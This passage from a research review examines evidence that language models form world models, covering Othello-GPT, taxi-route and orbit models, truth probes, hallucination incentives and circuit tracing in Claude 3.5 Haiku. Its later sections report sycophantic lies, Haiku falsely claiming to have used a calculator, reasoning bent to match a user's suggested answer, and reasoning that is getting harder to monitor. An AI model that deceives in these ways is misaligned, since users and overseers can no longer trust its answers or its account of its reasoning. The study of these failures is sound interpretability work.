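Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot update its board one move at a time, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by a group of students, concludes that the model instead uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Mitchell gives the example of a rule that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. Some rules are unreliable and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board.

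Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. She doubts that such rules would work on a ten-by-ten board. The students could not rule out that the model also contains a single compact method.

The objection is about how Othello-GPT computes the board. The interventions still show that the model represents the board and uses it, so it has a world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, though probably not by the definitions that require abstraction. The model's use of local rules is also less surprising than it sounds, because a move in Othello flips discs only in straight lines from the square played.

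A more serious complication is that the model doesn't always seem to need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the board is complete. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so a cruder method may be enough. Yet editing the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model apparently uses both methods.

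### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that legal moves are weak evidence of what a model has learned. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. In their view, a model has recovered a world only if it can produce every valid sequence and no invalid ones.

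They applied this standard to models trained on routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "N NW E". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with noise added to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, and the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

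The models did much worse on a test of consistency. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors didn't seem to explain the flaws in the model's map.

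They then sometimes replaced the model's turn with another legal one to force a detour. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of the shortest-route model's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. The shortest routes in the training data average about 41 tokens, so roughly a third of routes that long would include a detour. The model therefore seems to have failed almost every time it was forced to detour.

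MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) gave the public a simpler account than the paper did. It reported that detours "caused all the navigation models to fail" and quoted Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy to 67%. In the paper, 1% is the chance of a detour at each turn, and at that rate the random-walk model still produced valid routes 99% of the time.

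Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could read 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy, and could recover the next intersection for 89.2% of the legal moves they tested. To check that the model uses the map, they changed its internal position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials when they inserted a random intersection instead.

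Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's errors to a weak internal signal for its current position. The model's codes for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal is weak, the code for a wrong intersection can become stronger than the right one. This happens mainly on long rides that are still far from the destination, which are very rare in the training data. When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success in their toughest detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so a weak position signal may not be the whole explanation.

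Their defence covers only one of the three models:

| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | Valid routes, 75% chance | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with noise | 96% | 52% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 74% | 99.6% |

Without detours, the three models look equally good. Two were trained on efficient routes, which gave them little exposure to the streets that such routes avoid. The pattern is the same in Othello. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, a model trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

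### Planetary orbits and the missing law of gravity

A model that has learned how a world works should be able to pick up related tasks from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated planets. A model trained on 10 million sequences of positions predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect).

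The researchers then trained the model further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. A comparison program that had the true masses and positions did recover Newton's law, so the test could have detected the law if the model had learned it.

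This is good evidence that the model doesn't apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it has no world model. Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses, without any law of force. A model trained only to predict positions could do the same.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence for this in simpler models of their own. They first identified a problem with the original model's tokens, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. Before training, the model's representations of neighbouring bins are no more closely related than those of distant bins. Even after training, a linear probe could recover positions only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model could hardly compute distances or forces.

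Liu and colleagues' own models took coordinates as ordinary numbers. When a model could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the forces better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give a planet's location and velocity. The models that used 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, even though the forces, which belong to the deeper theory, were harder to recover from them. Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations, so they have not shown that the models use either the ellipses or the forces.

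The Othello and taxi models are also biased towards information that matters for the next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. The taxi model tends to represent intersections with the same legal turns similarly. Vafa and colleagues see this as a sign that models learn less than the full state. Beckmann and colleagues reply that it can exist alongside an accurate map and even makes the model more reliable, since a model that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn.

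### From small models to commercial systems

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general claim that a model trained to predict sequences of symbols cannot form a world model. It was trained only on lists of moves, yet it computed the state of the board and used it to predict moves. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves completely determine the board. A newspaper article leaves out most of the situation it describes and may contain errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the real world a model can reconstruct from text.

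It also doesn't show that a particular commercial system has a world model of a particular subject. The taxi models had the same training objective but formed very different maps because they learned from different routes. A language model's training text also covers some subjects far more thoroughly than others. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have at most local world models, which work for some subjects and not for others. If so, whether ChatGPT has a world model depends on the subject.

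Testing a commercial system's behaviour gives only limited evidence of what it represents internally. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about where three people were sitting. It solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the taxi study shows that a model can score poorly on consistency even when its internal map is accurate. Researchers have to examine a system's activations to find out what it represents about a subject, as they have done for places and dates in large language models.

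## Probes of internal states: places, plausibility and truth

Researchers can check a model of Othello square by square, but the world described in ordinary text is far too big for that. They can still check whether a language model's activations contain individual facts, such as the latitude of Nairobi or the country that Lima is in. They usually do this with linear probes, the kind that eventually recovered the board from Othello-GPT, and have looked for places, dates, the plausibility of events and, most controversially, truth.

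### How a linear probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers give a model statements that they know to be true or false. They record its activations at one layer, usually at the final token, where attention can have gathered information from the whole statement. Each record is a vector, h, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical formula:

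p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability that the statement is true, and μ is the average of the recorded vectors. Training the probe sets w, a list with one weight for each number in h. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Researchers call w a direction because a statement gets a higher p the further its activations lie in that direction.

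Suppose an invented model has only two activations, the average is μ = (2, 2), and training has settled on w = (1.5, 0):

| Statement | True? | h | h − μ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | 0.95 |
| Lima is in Peru | yes | (4, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.95 |
| Paris is in Peru | no | (0, 3) | (−2, 1) | 0.05 |
| Lima is in France | no | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | 0.05 |

If the new statement "Nairobi is in Kenya" produces the activations (3, 5), then p = σ(1.5 × 1 + 0 × 3) = 0.82. The probe correctly classifies the statement as true, even though Nairobi was not in its training set. The second activation, which seems to record which city the sentence is about, has a weight of 0 and doesn't affect the result.

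A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The later layers of this toy model might use only the second number, and the probe would work just as well. To test whether the model uses the first number, researchers would change (4, 3) to (0, 3) while it processes "Paris is in France" and see whether it then labels the statement false. They should also try a random change of the same size, since a large enough disturbance can alter any output.

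The labels are another weak point, because the four statements fit equally well whether the first number records truth or how often the city and the country appear together in text.

### Places and dates

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark published *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, a study of Llama 2, then a current open-weight model. They gave the model the names of places, historical figures and works of art, and trained linear probes to output a latitude and longitude or a date. For these quantities the probe outputs the weighted sum itself, without applying σ. The probes gave good estimates for names outside their training set, so the model had acquired a rough map and timeline from text.

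The model may well have learned the map from word statistics, since writers tend to mention nearby places together. But the strong version of claim 2 is that a model has no internal states with the structure of the world, so the probes are evidence against it however the model learned the map. They don't show whether the model uses the map to answer questions.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers found a direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The researchers fixed the direction's activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form. Claude replied that it was the bridge, with a beautiful orange colour and sweeping cables. The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but the experiment did not test whether Claude uses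 a bridge's location to work anything out.

### Plausible, impossible and nonsensical events

Many things, including rare words and odd style, can lower the probability a model gives a sentence, so its output probabilities are a poor guide to whether it distinguishes unlikely events from impossible ones. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction in the activations instead.

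Its main test sentences come from *Shades of Zero* (2025). In them, someone chills a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable, meaning nonsense). People in that study gave impossible and nonsensical events almost the same likelihood, near zero, but could still tell them apart, so the four categories differ in more than likelihood.

Lepori and colleagues computed a direction for each pair of categories by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for its partner and averaging the differences over many sentence pairs. They then used these directions to sort sentences from three other collections, including some that described other kinds of impossibility, such as a person about to be born with two wings. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as the model's own sentence probabilities,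 and sometimes much better. The directions also worked better when a nonsensical sentence used related words, as in research "funded by the microscope", and had to be distinguished from a merely odd one, as in research "funded by the traveler".

Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?*, a press release, puts the accuracy at roughly 85 per cent even for improbable against impossible events. It also reports that where people split evenly between two categories, "the models were assigning roughly 50% probability as well". This skips a step. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to people's answers, using the positions of sentences along the directions as inputs, and the percentages came from that model. The match is still informative, because the same procedure did much worse with sentence probabilities as its input. These are results for Google's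 Gemma-2-9B, with scenarios that begin "Someone is about to":

| Scenario | People who called it possible | Estimate from activations | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The evidence that models use these directions is weaker. When Lepori and colleagues added the "impossible" direction to a small Gemma model's activations, the model completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "telescope" and "microscope" instead of "tape measure". They call this evidence preliminary. They compared the steered text only with unsteered text, not with text steered in a random direction, so some of the strangeness may come from disturbing the activations at all.

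### Four meanings of "no truth signal"

People who say that a language model has no notion of truth may mean any of four things:

- Training does not reward truth.
- No internal state tracks truth.
- The output ignores any such state.
- The answers are unreliable.

Unreliable answers alone do not show that the internal state is missing, since the output may not reflect it.

The point about training is nearly right. As Goldstein and Levinstein say, pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth, although post-training adds other rewards. But there may be indirect pressure, because falsehoods tend to appear together, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false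 can better predict the second.

They worked out the benefit for a simple world. Each text states two facts. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of text it is saves the model this many bits of loss on the second fact:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit if half the texts are truthful, and only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer model to learn to distinguish true texts from false ones. When 99 per cent of its training texts were truthful, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and after about 7,500 a linear probe could suddenly separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct answer a lower probability when the text had started with a falsehood.

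The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, and an accurate article can report several of those. In a more persuasive test, Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending of a sentence a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. If Ravfogel and colleagues are right, training a model to predict text rewards it for tracking truth without rewarding it for being truthful, and a model that detects a falsehood becomes more likely to add another.

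### Truth directions and where they fail

Collin Burns and colleagues began the search for an internal truth signal in 2022. Without using labels, they looked for a direction in the model's internal states that gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that simple linear probes for truth trained on one topic also worked on others. Their interventions made models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

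Earlier in 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested a different set of probes, which other researchers had trained only on affirmative sentences, and found that they failed on negated ones. This could happen in the toy example if the first number represents whether a city and a country belong together. "Paris is not in Peru" would still produce (0, 3), and the probe would give this true sentence a probability of 0.05.

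Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is wrong every time. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. On negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. The same kind of probe handled both in the middle layers. The early layers apparently represent something about the wording, and a direction closer to truth appears later.

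*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes that negation is a general obstacle and suggests that success depends more on the model than on the probe. It tested models of increasing ability, from Llama 2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. However, it used a low standard for successful transfer, which was any AUROC above 0.5 (chance level).

Harder statements are a more lasting problem for probes. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, little better than guessing, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations contained some information about whether the longer statements were true, but not along the direction that worked for the short ones. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did badly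 on sums with two or three. The researchers did not check whether the models could answer these questions, so in some cases the activations may not have contained a correct answer.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But probes trained on these kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To create these lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked again as a user with a PhD who favoured a different answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.

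A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that some truth directions are general and others are specific to a subject, and that a probe trained on one subject learns a mixture of both. This would explain why earlier studies disagreed. They acknowledge that a general direction is not much help in detecting a new kind of lie when researchers can find that direction only by training on every kind.

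Post-training appears to make sycophantic answers harder to detect with probes trained on ordinary truths. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

The claim that no internal state differs between true and false statements is therefore wrong for the models researchers have examined, at least for simple facts. It is less certain what the state represents. Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their experiments as whatever appears most often in the training data, so a signal of this kind would mark a sufficiently common error as true. The evidence also comes mostly from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the leading systems of late 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers probes for a commercial model, though not truth probes in particular, and reports that they work poorly on long inputs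 and conversations with many turns.

### Whether the output follows the signal

Ravfogel and colleagues also intervened on Llama 3 8B. They took the average activations for true and for false statements and added three times the difference between them to the model's activations. The correct answer tended to become more likely, even after misleading sentences. The output does not ignore the signal, then, but the influence can be slight. In a similar test on 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues measured this quantity before and after steering:

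log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one subject raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds by about 5 per cent. The general truth direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07. The direction that best detects falsehood across subjects may therefore play no part in producing the answer.

Sycophancy is the clearest case of a model's output departing from what it can otherwise produce. The model answers a question differently when the user has stated a preference. "The output does not always follow the signal" is a fair description of these results.

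### Why models state falsehoods confidently

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work at OpenAI, opens with an example from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The model was asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper gives one explanation for such errors in base models and another for those in finished assistants.

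The explanation for base models compares writing a statement with judging one. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. In a judging test, half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any base model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as judged valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

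error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

Suppose a person's birthday is not in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. It gets the valid half of the test wrong, for an error rate of 0.5. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7 per cent. Picking a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

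How often a base model faces such questions depends on how many facts appear only once in its training text. If many birthdays appear once, many others probably do not appear at all. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats capitals constantly.

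The argument applies to any system fitted to the distribution of a body of text, even one that produces whole documents at once instead of predicting the next token. It requires a model to lack a truth signal only for facts it had no means of learning. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory defined a "fact" as whatever the source documents contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper connects this to truth by assuming that the training text has no errors. Real text has errors, which should make models hallucinate more.

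An assistant could still say "I don't know", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, stresses that this makes hallucinations avoidable. The paper blames their persistence on tests. Of ten popular benchmarks that its authors reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses at the other 40 and gets ten right, while the other declines to answer them:

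| Points lost per wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

Ordinary scoring rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 points therefore makes guessing worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence.

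Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add real cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it declined to answer more often. The team also tested four leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, after telling them the penalty for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

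These results show that the models were overconfident and that common tests reward guessing, but not that the tests caused the overconfidence. Showing that would require an experiment in which developers trained otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the further step of inferring a belief from a truth signal. During a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides action and is consistent with other commitments, much as belief is, so a probe could find either. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and should stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance may change. Friedman and Duede conclude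 that researchers need to observe a model's behaviour across many contexts as well as its activations. They also doubt that probes can separate truth from closely related properties such as "widely believed by experts".

This is a good objection to calling a truth direction a belief, which would be a form of claim 5. It gives much less support to the strong version of claim 3, which denies that any such state exists. An experiment could test the objection by changing the penalty for a wrong answer and checking whether the truth signal changes or only the decision to answer does. Results from Poulis and colleagues give a reason to expect some change in the signal. When they put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction that separated true from false became almost unrelated to the one they had found without the question.

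## Traced computations inside working models

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a fact, but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. The strong version of claim 1 is that there are no intermediate steps between the two. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published two papers on their search for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to tasks from naming state capitals to writing rhymes.

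### How researchers trace a computation

Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a block of units called neurons, which process the information gathered at each token. Neurons are hard to interpret because a single one may respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to approximate the neurons' output using many more units, called features. A training penalty keeps most features inactive at any moment. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 were active at an average token. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

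The researchers then run the model on one prompt and draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A = a × w

where a is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection from s to t. The arrows that lead into a feature add up to its total input. With invented numbers, the input to a feature that makes "Austin" more likely could look like this:

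| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "name a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.3 |

The error term covers whatever the imitation misses. Nobody can interpret it, but its size shows how incomplete the explanation is. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original model and treat them as fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes about nine in ten of the graph's nodes, which loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, and the researchers sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

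A finished graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku, because it describes the imitation. The researchers test it by suppressing a group of features in Haiku itself or replacing that group with another.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A model could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have learned that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" and "capital". The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", but "Dallas" features also connected directly to "Austin".

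When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

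The swap contradicts the strong version of claim 1, because the answer depended on an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The direct connections are the kind of word association the slogan describes, so it is right about part of the computation. The balance between the direct and two-step routes may vary by question, and Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier studies did not always find the two-step route.

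In a medical example, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain below the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and asked Haiku for one further symptom to check. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. The prompt never named that condition, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku instead suggested decreased appetite, a common symptom of the other diagnosis it had represented, bile-duct and gallbladder disease. This was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against treating it as a reason to trust a model's medical answers.

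A record of which words follow which would also have to be separate for each language. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the groups they had identified as multilingual were active in all three. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of the question. The synonym features had to be about four times their normal strength for this to work, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

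### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku can represent possible rhymes before it starts a line, even though it outputs one token at a time. When they asked for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break between the two lines. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal.

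Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku write a different line that ended in "habit". The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, Haiku had originally written a line ending in "night", but with the "green" features added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the same change had no effect at any other token, so the choice happened at the line break.

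This contradicts the part of claim 1 that denies planning, but not the weak version, since Haiku still produced its line one token at a time. The evidence covers planning only one line ahead, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the imitation had no features for the other planned words, or Haiku sometimes improvises. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale (2026)*, a later study using similar tools, links this kind of planning to model size.

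### Two ways to describe how a model adds

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path deals only with the last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates features for sums that end in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. Together, the two results give 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

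Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing the feature for a first number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the feature for the 9 instead, the answer should by the same logic have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, it helped Haiku predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year can be computed as 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

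Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a less flattering description of machine arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied four open-weight models, including two sizes of Llama 3, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced each one's activations in turn with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In the second half of Llama 3 8B's layers, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to explain most of the model's arithmetic performance.

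Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. The models still solved many of these problems because several rules contribute to each answer. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. These heuristics are much like the local rules that researchers found in Othello-GPT.

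Ameisen and colleagues say their results broadly agree with this. Whether it supports claim 1 depends on the version of the claim. The rule for results between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000, so it is not a record of which answer followed which problem. But unlike the method people learn at school, a collection of overlapping rules is not guaranteed to work for numbers of any length. Llama 3 8B did make mistakes, and Nikankin and colleagues traced them to rules that gave the right answer too little support. This is good evidence for sceptics who accept that models generalise but think they do so shallowly.

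The finding may not apply to every model. The models in the study read numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, so they could not easily work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues say a model with one token per digit might use a different method. They also tested only immediate answers. A current assistant can write out its working or run a calculator, and these methods need not have the same weaknesses.

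### When a model's explanation doesn't match its computation

After Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same parallel paths as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, and separately learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

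This counts against claim 5, at least for readers who treat a model's account of its reasoning as a report of what happened inside it. Haiku's answer and explanation both look like a pupil's, but it reaches the answer by a different process. It had, though, in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

Written reasoning can go wrong in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute on its own. In one case, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In another, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The problem's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5 and reported the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reported cosine changed to fit it.

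Lindsey and colleagues call Haiku's false claim to have used a calculator bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. Hicks and colleagues apply the word in the same sense to everything a chatbot writes. But on an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, Haiku did compute the root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The label therefore fits some of Haiku's answers better than others. Even the calculator example is uncertain, because the graph could have missed a calculation.

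The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This makes the mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its computation more important. Researchers have started using tracing to look for such mismatches systematically. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds a graph for individual sentences of a model's written reasoning to compare the text with the computation behind it.

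### Familiar names and the "can't answer" state

A model that produces confident falsehoods may still have an internal signal for whether it has the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied this with a made-up name. Haiku, used as a base model, completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When they put the same thing to the assistant as a question, the response was an apology and a statement that it had no record of such a person.

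The graph showed that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name switches them off. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for a known person suppressed them, and Haiku answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical".

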